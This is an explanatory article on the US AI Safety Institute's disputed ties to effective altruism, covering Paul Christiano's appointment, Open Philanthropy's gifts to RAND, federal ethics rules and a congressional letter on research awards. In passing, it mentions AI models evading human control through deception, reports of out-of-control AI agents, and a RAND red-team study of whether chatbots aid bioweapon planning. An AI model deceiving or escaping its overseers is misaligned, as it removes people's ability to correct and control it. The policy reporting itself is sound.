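# Effective-altruism ties and the US AI Safety Institute: the staff and research-award disputes and their political use

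## The institute, the effective altruism movement and its main funder

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and wrote guidance on their safety. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. Within months the institute drew criticism for its links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises preventing an AI catastrophe. Critics objected mainly to the hiring of the AI researcher Paul Christiano for a senior post and to a possible research grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank. They included House members of both parties, anonymous NIST employees and later Senate Republicans,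 though they did not all object to the same things. The office has since changed its name twice.

### NIST and its measurement culture

Congress founded NIST in 1901 because American industry had what NIST (2009) calls a "second-rate measurement infrastructure", behind those of Britain and Germany. The agency still counts measurement science and "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies. Traceability means that a chain of calibrations connects the reading on a factory gauge to a primary standard. NIST keeps the primary standards for the whole country, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional body. A scientist trained in this tradition asks what exactly a test measures, how large its error is, and whether another laboratory would get the same number.

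NIST staff brought the same habits to computing, evaluating automated fingerprint systems from the 1960s and later face recognition and search technology. Elham Tabassi, who led the agency's work on trustworthy AI, described this history to two House subcommittees in 2023. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, she said that an accuracy score cannot show whether an AI system is fit for use, because the possible harm depends on where people use it. She also said that NIST's projects covered only a small part of the research that proper testing would need.

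NIST cannot make anyone follow its advice. Its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary, and companies can ignore it without penalty. They adopt such a document only if they think it is sound and trust that no competitor or faction has shaped it to serve its own interests. Tabassi says companies adopt NIST's guidance because the agency works in the open, through workshops, public requests for information and successive drafts, and because people trust the results. About 1,000 people joined a public working group on generative AI that NIST started in June 2023. News From The States cites NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework as an example of guidance made this way that private companies have widely adopted.

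Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, saw a threat to this arrangement. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024), he argued that once NIST judges particular AI systems, interested parties have a reason to lobby over the results, and that an "increasingly politicized" institute could damage the neutrality of the whole agency. The warning has some force, although NIST had already been judging other people's fingerprint software for sixty years. AI was different because experts disagreed, and still do, about how to measure the danger of a general-purpose model, whereas nobody disputes what a false fingerprint match is.

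### How the institute came into being

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international AI safety summit. Later accounts often conflate the two events. For example, a March 2024 VentureBeat report paraphrased Divyansh Kaushik, a policy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that the order gave certain tasks to "NIST and the AISI", although the institute had not been announced when Biden signed the order.

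The order never mentions an AI Safety Institute. The full text, on the government's GovInfo site, assigns the relevant tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" the director of NIST. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework and start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

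The red-teaming guidelines were meant especially for "dual-use foundation models". Biden's order defined these as large, general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. The order gave much of the work on weapons to other departments. The Department of Energy was to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security was to assess how people might misuse AI to make such weapons.

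The Commerce Department created the institute to "support the responsibilities" that the order had given the department, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The release attributes the institute to "the direction of President Biden", though the order itself did not ask for it. Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

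Congress passed no law establishing the institute, so its mission was not fixed in statute and a later secretary could redirect, rename or close it without asking Congress. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group lobbying for legislation, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the institute's scope could shift or that the department could eliminate it. Because the order had not created the institute, President Donald Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not abolish it. By mid-2026, FedScoop reported, a bill to put the body into law had cleared the House science committee.

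Congress funded the institute in its 2024 appropriations bill. Two Republican and two Democratic senators welcomed $10 million in initial funding in a statement of 7 March 2024, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). VentureBeat, reporting an announcement by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, gave the figure as "up to $10 million". The senators expected NIST to spend the money on experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research center, and the institute's consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that had signed agreements to work with it on guidelines. An appropriation of this kind funds an office but does not give it a permanent legal basis.

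### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) started as a way of thinking about charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Members compared causes by the good each dollar would do. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, defines EA as an "intellectual project" of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. In the 2010s the movement focused mostly on causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare.

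The effective altruism movement took up AI largely because of longtermism, which MacAskill defines in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that people not yet born matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be vastly more of them if humanity survives. On this reasoning, even a small reduction in the chance of a permanent catastrophe could do more good than almost any donation to help people alive now. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and other outcomes, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

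Many in the movement came to see advanced AI as a risk of this kind, though plenty of effective altruists still work on malaria. Those who worry about AI believe, in Forlini's summary, that it has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. A person can share this fear without being a longtermist, since a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive today.

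The movement's reputation suffered badly from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, for a time EA's most famous supporter. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed a year before the institute existed. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the conviction damaged EA's reputation. That damage carried over into coverage of the institute. In March 2024, a VentureBeat report described the movement to readers as something many people consider "cult-like" and called Bankman-Fried a "jailbird" in the same sentence.

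Open Philanthropy is the largest funder with links to EA. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has funded AI safety work for years, and in 2017 it reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies. A grant from Open Philanthropy is only weak evidence of what the recipient's staff believe. The same caution applies to other links to EA. Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that the early staff and funders of Anthropic, another leading AI company, had deep EA ties, but neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

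### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Researchers had been arguing about which dangers of AI deserve attention first since well before 2023. Some put catastrophe first, while others start from harms that already happen, such as biased hiring software, fraud and disinformation, and see talk of extinction as a distraction. VentureBeat summarized the second group's complaint as a neglect of "current, measurable" risks. Emily Bender of the University of Washington, a critic of effective altruism, told the website Ars Technica that "NIST has been directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios", a remark McBride quotes. She blamed language in the executive order.

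NIST had made bias one of its main subjects before the institute existed. Its guidance warned that most efforts to address bias dealt with computational causes, such as unrepresentative data, and overlooked human and institutional ones. Testers can measure bias in a face-recognition system by comparing its error rates across groups of people, but they have no past cases of AI takeover to count. Kaushik told VentureBeat that a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models put NIST in "uncharted territory", and that he understood why its scientists were apprehensive.

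People who put catastrophe first reply that waiting for data on a disaster that can happen only once would mean acting too late. They add that testers can already measure some of the abilities such a disaster would require, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help with a pathogen. This reply is fair for weapons and hacking but weaker for loss of control, because a model's behaviour in a test may not reliably predict its behaviour outside one.

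The order gave NIST reason to work on both kinds of problem. In the opening section of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation alongside risks to national security. The order mentions evading human control later, in a definition that also includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bender's phrase could apply at most to the passage on human control, and even there it has become less convincing. By November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, was describing public anxiety over mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents.

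The complaint about priorities holds even if the catastrophic risks are real. The institute had $10 million, so hiring a specialist to test for weapons risks left less money to hire one to study bias. Some of the earliest criticism of the institute's EA ties came from people who held this view, and they objected partly to what an effective altruist would choose to work on. That differs from alleging a conflict of interest, in which an official, or the official's former employer or funder, stands to gain from the official's decisions.

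### The three names

The same body, an institute until June 2025 and a center since, has had these names:

- 1 November 2023: US AI Safety Institute (AISI).
- 3 June 2025: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- Autumn 2026: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported the change in the government's vocabulary on 30 September, and the center was using its new name by 8 November.

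## The ties between people, money and the institute, and the ethics rules that apply

### Paul Christiano's career

Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the institute in April 2024. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, mainly for abilities relevant to national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Companies making such models included OpenAI, his former employer, and Anthropic, which he had helped oversee until that month.

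Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was spread over three years, so it overlapped with his time there. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could have spent some of it on Christiano's team. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the arrangement as a partnership.

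He went on to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on the same problem. Open Philanthropy lists two general-support grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. It made the first in March 2022 and the second that November, according to *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The second grant covered two years, so it had about seven months left when Christiano joined the institute. Christiano also launched a project at ARC that tested AI companies' models from outside. It later became a separate nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). Before the split, ARC could have spent Open Philanthropy's money on the project.

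Christiano may have kept a seat on ARC's board. The grants database Grantable reproduces a 2024 tax filing in which ARC listed him as a board member working 15 minutes a week, with no pay shown. Nonprofits list everyone who served at any time in the year a filing covers, so he could have left before he entered government.

His tie to Anthropic was a trusteeship, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced in September 2023. He was one of the first five trustees of a body that holds a special class of the company's stock, which gives them power to elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years. It called them "financially disinterested" because the arrangement is meant to keep them from having any financial stake in the company. The other trustees were Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND; the heads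 of two global health and development charities; and Zach Robinson, who then ran the US arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to take the federal job, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser at the center, so the two roles apparently overlapped.

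None of these positions required him to be an effective altruist. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) called him "a key figure in EA and AI safety research circles", but a hostile writer's description is weaker evidence than a job or a grant, both of which leave records.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

RAND, which the institute was considering for a research award, received far more from Open Philanthropy than ARC did. Published totals for 2023 run from "more than $15 million" to $25 million, because writers added up different gifts. Open Philanthropy made three that year:

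- **April:** $5.5 million for fellowships and research on emerging technology, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.
- **May:** $10 million for biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy itself later put this gift at $14 million, perhaps because it had added money.
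- **October:** $10.5 million for emerging technology, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

Politico's October 2023 article counted only the April and May gifts, which total $15.5 million. Senator Ted Cruz gave a figure of $16 million in a September 2024 letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. That is the sum of the April and October gifts, which Open Philanthropy made for its work on AI risk, so it is the right figure for AI. All three gifts total $26 million, or $30 million if the biosecurity gift was $14 million. The Daily Beast's $25 million is probably a rounded total of all three.

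Some of the $16 million paid for work other than AI research. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend each gift, and he divided the October money among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies and a research fund on technology and security. The funding continued after the dispute over the institute. Open Philanthropy lists gifts of $5 million and $2.5 million for 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so Open Philanthropy provided a small share of its total funding but possibly a large share of the funding for its AI work.

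RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. Open Philanthropy left the spending to Matheny, which kept it out of the choice of individual projects but also made the relationship depend heavily on him. Open Philanthropy had praised his earlier work, and he presumably hoped for further gifts.

Matheny had other links to the same funder. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, with $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. He then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before going to RAND. In his letter, Cruz also lists a seat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government and which Open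 Philanthropy also funds. Politico called Matheny "a luminary in the effective altruist community". His posts and the funding are on record, but that description, like the one of Christiano, is a journalist's.

Open Philanthropy and RAND were also linked through Anthropic in October 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who recommended that month's gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny was one of the trustees with power over some of the board's seats. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's trusteeship for conflicts. An outsider would have had to gather this information from several sources. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, decision-makers consider such relationships before they approve a grant, but since August 2017 the funder has generally not published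 them.

Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he did so "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Cruz still described him as a trustee nine months later, citing Anthropic's original announcement.

### RAND's part in the executive order

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped write Biden's executive order. According to Cruz's summary of the report, RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which gave NIST the tasks that the Commerce Department then created the institute to support. If the report is right, RAND staff helped define the work of an office that soon afterwards considered paying RAND to do some of it.

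A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions of Biden's order. Cruz considered this an attempt to play down RAND's role, and wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. These statements are compatible, since Matheny's staff could have supplied text without him. The disagreement is over how much of RAND's wording ended up in the order.

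Cruz argued that the order contained all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Such a match could arise because RAND wrote much of section 4, or because the White House agreed with ideas already in circulation. In April 2023, the month of the first Open Philanthropy gift, Alstott had emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

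RAND and CSET also advised Congress in public. Matheny and CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, were two of the five witnesses at the House Science Committee's June 2023 hearing on AI, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The other three came from a venture capital firm, the AI company Hugging Face and Harvard. Six months later, the committee questioned the institute's plans to fund outside research.

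### Horizon fellows and staff on loan

An agency that lacks experts can borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The lenders are mostly universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits. An assignment works like this:

1. The agency and the home organisation sign an agreement that sets out the person's duties, the length of the assignment and who pays. It can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more.
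2. The home organisation usually keeps the person on its payroll. The agency may repay all of the salary, part of it or none.
3. The agency directs the work, and the federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the borrowed person as they would to a regular employee.
4. The agreement becomes a government record. Agencies do not routinely publish these agreements, so outsiders often have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

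Whether the government reimburses the salary matters a great deal to the charge of outside influence. Ben Buchanan, who ran a cybersecurity and AI project at CSET, went to the White House on an IPA assignment after Matheny recruited him. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore bore the cost of his White House work. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but neither was subsidising Buchanan's government salary.

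Buchanan defended the assignment in April 2026, telling the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress passed the act to bring academics with technical knowledge into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The reimbursement records support his defense on the question of money, but they cannot show whether CSET's donor influenced his views. The *Examiner* conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

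Horizon's arrangement is more open to criticism, because Horizon pays its fellows with philanthropic money. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the organisation in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were then working in Congress, at think tanks, and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Horizon had placed fellows with the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Senate committee had since hired its fellow full-time. Much of the later criticism of the institute came from these two committees.

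Host offices told Politico that their own staff supervised the fellows. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also wrote that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

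Politico published its list of Horizon fellows' placements a few weeks before the institute existed, so the list cannot show whether a fellow ever worked there. It documents fellows elsewhere in the government. A claim that Open Philanthropy paid for staff at the institute would need separate evidence.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He called the congressional placements a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument depends on whether the funder could gain financially. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI grant was not an investment and that rules for the most powerful models would burden the leading companies most. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of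 California, Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would instead entrench a few rich companies, because only they could cope with it.

Raji's point is plausible. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic after joining its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the *Examiner*. The transfer meant that he would not profit personally, but it left the charity with an interest in Anthropic's success. It also came after the events Stretton was criticising.

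Other donors have also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to older fellowship schemes, including one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. These precedents show that effective altruists did not invent the practice, but they don't answer Stretton's objection, which applies equally to Schmidt.

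### The other leaders and the consortium

Christiano was one of seven people on the institute's leadership team in April 2024. Two of them, Kelly and Tabassi, had been in place since February. Raimondo named the other four alongside him:

- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, an anthropologist who directed an AI division at the University of Southern California and had managed research programmes for defense and intelligence agencies.
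- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, a lawyer from another part of the Commerce Department.
- Rob Reich, senior adviser, a Stanford political scientist on public service leave, who was to bring in the views of civil society groups.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, who had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and then at the White House.

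The criticism of EA ties on this team was about Christiano. Russell and Matheny had both worked at IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, but a shared former employer is very weak evidence that they share views. Christiano's job matters more than the fact that he was only one member of the team. Kelly ran the institute and Campbell ran its operations, while Christiano was responsible for testing models, the work that a belief about catastrophic risk would affect most.

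The consortium was much larger, with more than 200 members when the Commerce Department launched it in February 2024, including Apple, Bank of America and many universities. At least four were research or advocacy groups that Politico had identified as recipients of Open Philanthropy money: RAND, CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for AI Safety. METR also belonged, as did OpenAI, which had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2017. Even a dozen such groups would have made up only about 6% of the membership. Members signed cooperative research agreements, under which an agency can share staff and facilities with its partners but cannot pay them. Joining therefore gave RAND, like the 200 or so other members, a say in the institute's guidelines but no federal money.

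### What the ethics rules require

Federal law treats these ties very differently from one another. The main conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids executive-branch employees to work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or any organisation they serve as a director, trustee or employee. The statute covers "particular matters", such as a grant, a contract or a rule aimed at one industry, but not broad policy. An employee can comply by staying out of the matter (recusal), selling the asset, leaving the outside post or getting a waiver.

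The Office of Government Ethics adds an impartiality rule for relationships that involve no money. For a year after leaving an organisation where they were an employee, director or trustee, officials should keep out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Their agency can authorise them to take part if its need for them outweighs that doubt. Another statute, section 209, bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work, but the IPA lets a home organisation keep paying the people it lends.

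Applied to the ties above, the rules give these results:

| Tie | Kind | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's job at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | Past employment | Nothing by 2024, unless he still had a financial interest in the company |
| Christiano's role at ARC | Past employment, board seat | Recusal from matters involving ARC for a year after leaving; while on the board, recusal from matters affecting its finances |
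| Christiano's Anthropic trusteeship | Past trusteeship | Probable recusal from matters involving Anthropic until April 2025, unless authorised |
| Christiano's OpenAI Foundation seat | Current board seat | Recusal from matters affecting the foundation's finances while he works for the center, unless he has a waiver |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC and OpenAI | Funding of an employer | Nothing |
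| Christiano and Matheny as fellow trustees | Association | Nothing specific |
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND | Funding of an outside body | Nothing for officials; researchers seeking a federal award must disclose their other research support |
| RAND's drafts for the executive order | Outside advice | Nothing for RAND, whose staff were not federal employees |
| A Horizon fellow in a federal agency | Outside salary | Recusal from matters affecting Horizon's finances |

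The Anthropic trusteeship was the most pressing of these ties in 2024. That August, four months after Christiano arrived, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. The impartiality rule covers tests of a single company's model. The trust Christiano had served is legally separate from Anthropic, but it exists to choose the company's directors, so few reasonable observers would find the separation reassuring. The institute also had a good reason to authorise him, since it had hired him to run these tests.

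His resignation from the trust ended the more serious problem. If he had stayed, section 208 would have applied to him as a trustee of a body that held Anthropic stock, whether or not he could profit personally. The OpenAI Foundation seat raises the same problem more strongly, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and the center tests OpenAI's models. An adviser on the foundation's board would have to stay out of that testing or get a waiver.

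The steps on public record are Christiano's and Matheny's resignations from the trust and Moskovitz's transfer of his shares. Only Christiano's resignation related to a post at the institute. Outsiders seldom learn of recusals inside an agency, because an official can usually recuse simply by not working on the matter. Senior officials file public financial reports that list their recent outside positions, but many less senior officials file confidential ones.

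The law requires much less of Horizon fellows than Stretton's standard would. Under section 208, a fellow in an agency has to avoid matters that affect Horizon's finances, because Horizon is the fellow's employer. The section does not cover the finances of Open Philanthropy, which funds Horizon, or of the companies in which Open Philanthropy's donors invest. A fellow could therefore write a policy on AI licensing without breaking section 208, even if the policy raised the value of Anthropic. Fellows in Congress are subject to House and Senate rules instead of section 208.

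Belief in effective altruism triggers none of these duties. The impartiality rule covers organisations in which an official actively participates, for instance by holding office or speaking for the group, but paying dues or donating does not count. The Office of Government Ethics also states in the rule that officials need not stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views, so an official who thinks AI could end civilisation may still test AI models. Critics who feared that Christiano's convictions would shape the institute's work were questioning his appointment, a choice the ethics rules leave to the Commerce Department.

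## The planned research awards and the House Science Committee's letter

Four months before Raimondo named Christiano, NIST was already in a dispute with Congress over the institute's money. The agency planned to pay outside organisations to do AI safety research through extramural research awards, and members of the House Science Committee wanted to know how it would choose the recipients.

### From the briefing to the letter

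On 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, NIST reportedly told committee staff that it planned to make research awards to two outside groups. If that account is right, NIST had recipients in mind before most researchers could have known there was anything to apply for. Officials did not mention the awards at a listening session they held on 17 November or when they briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The plan may still have been unsettled, but the committee knew of awards that NIST had not announced to anyone else.

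On 14 December six members of the committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. According to Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they were:

- **Full committee:** Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat.
- **Research and technology subcommittee:** Mike Collins of Georgia, the Republican chairman, and Haley Stevens of Michigan, the senior Democrat.
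- **Investigations and oversight subcommittee:** Jay Obernolte of California, the Republican chairman, and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the senior Democrat.

Three Democrats and three Republicans signed the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as a partisan attack. Several of the signatories also wanted the institute to have more money. Ten weeks later, Stevens and Obernolte asked House appropriators for an additional $10 million to establish it, and Lofgren signed their request, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

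### What the members objected to

The members complained that they could find "no notice of funding opportunity, announced competition, or public posting" for the awards, according to Riotta (2023), *Lawmakers Push NIST for Transparency in AI Research Funding*. In a notice of funding opportunity, a federal agency announces that money is available and explains who may apply and how it will judge applications. Without one, a qualified university laboratory would not know to apply, and nobody outside the agency could check why NIST preferred one group to another.

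They contrasted this with the consortium, which NIST had publicly invited organisations to join and for which it was accepting letters of interest until 15 January 2024. Consortium members would get no federal money and would pay $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. NIST had therefore been more open about an arrangement that cost taxpayers little than about its planned awards of public money.

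The other complaint was about the quality of AI safety research. The members wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts. Researchers also disagreed about what the field covered and how to define its terms. In a passage quoted in DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), the members accused organisations of making speculative claims without evidence, reporting results that others could not reproduce and hiding behind secrecy. They also criticised evaluation methods that "lack construct validity", meaning that the methods do not measure what they are supposed to measure. A multiple-choice biology exam, for instance, may be a poor measure of whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work.

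NIST scientists would recognise these as ordinary questions about measurement, which apply as much to a company's unpublished safety tests as to a nonprofit's report on catastrophe. The members complained about speculative claims of "benefits or risks", so their criticism also covered people who exaggerate what AI will achieve. They did not connect the word "self-referential" to effective altruism, but critics of the movement often describe its AI safety researchers as a closed circle who cite one another, and a reader who shares that view could make the connection.

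The committee members asked for a briefing on how the institute would make awards and use its funds, and they expected NIST to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded research. They did not ask NIST to cancel the awards or exclude anyone.

In the letter, the members did not mention effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, allege a conflict of interest, or name RAND as a recipient. They mentioned RAND only in footnote 11, where they cited one of its reports as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Foushee's office did not mention RAND or effective altruism in its press release the next day. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), which reported the dispute from the letter, did not mention them either.

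### How RAND and effective altruism entered the story

In late December, Politico cited two anonymous sources as saying that RAND was to be NIST's research partner. It also described RAND's links to effective altruism and technology billionaires. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the connection to RAND. Politico had already reported Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND and RAND's help with Biden's executive order, so its readers had reason to see the award as part of a pattern.

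The account from Politico's anonymous sources is plausible. The committee's staff had heard about two recipients on 2 November, and six weeks later the members chose a RAND report to illustrate weak research. That choice would make sense if the staff knew RAND was about to receive public money. But the report was recent, and its subject, AI and biological weapons, was prominent in the executive order. A staff member looking for an example might have picked it without knowing about an award. The footnote is therefore weak support for the account.

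Other outlets soon dropped the distinction between what the members had written and what the sources had told Politico. DailyAI acknowledged on 27 December that the letter did not name RAND as a recipient, but its headline attributed the concern about RAND to Congress. In February 2024 VentureBeat reported that the lawmakers "were particularly concerned" about a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. Its March article on NIST staff's opposition to Christiano said the complaint about transparency had centred on a possible grant to RAND. Someone who read only these later articles would reasonably conclude that six members of Congress had objected to RAND in writing.

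The confusion matters because the two versions call for different remedies. If the problem was the lack of a competition, NIST could have fixed it by announcing one, and RAND could have applied and perhaps won. Even a fair competition would not have resolved an objection to RAND's funders.

An award to RAND would also have raised a concern about self-dealing that the members did not mention, because RAND had reportedly helped draft NIST's tasks in the executive order. Federal contracting rules call a similar problem an organisational conflict of interest. A firm that writes the specifications for a job may have to stay out of the bidding, because it could have written them to suit itself. These rules cover contracts, not grants, and an executive order is much more general than a specification. The concern is still reasonable, and it would apply to a think tank with no links to effective altruism.

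### The RAND report in footnote 11

In October 2023, RAND published preliminary findings on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help people carry out a biological attack. The report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), found that a model could produce worrying text, but left open whether the text would make any practical difference to an attacker. DailyAI quoted a more alarming line from the report, that models "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack", and called the research "unsubtle AI fearmongering".

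The members had some grounds for choosing this example. A model can produce alarming text that merely repeats what anyone can find online. To show that a model adds to the danger, a researcher has to compare people who have one with people who don't. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the October report did not yet include results from such a comparison.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in January 2024, six weeks after the House Science Committee's letter. In their experiment, teams played attackers and wrote plans for fictional scenarios. Every team could use the internet, and some could also use a language model. The researchers assigned the teams at random, which made it less likely that the most capable people would all end up with a model. Experts then scored how workable the plans were.

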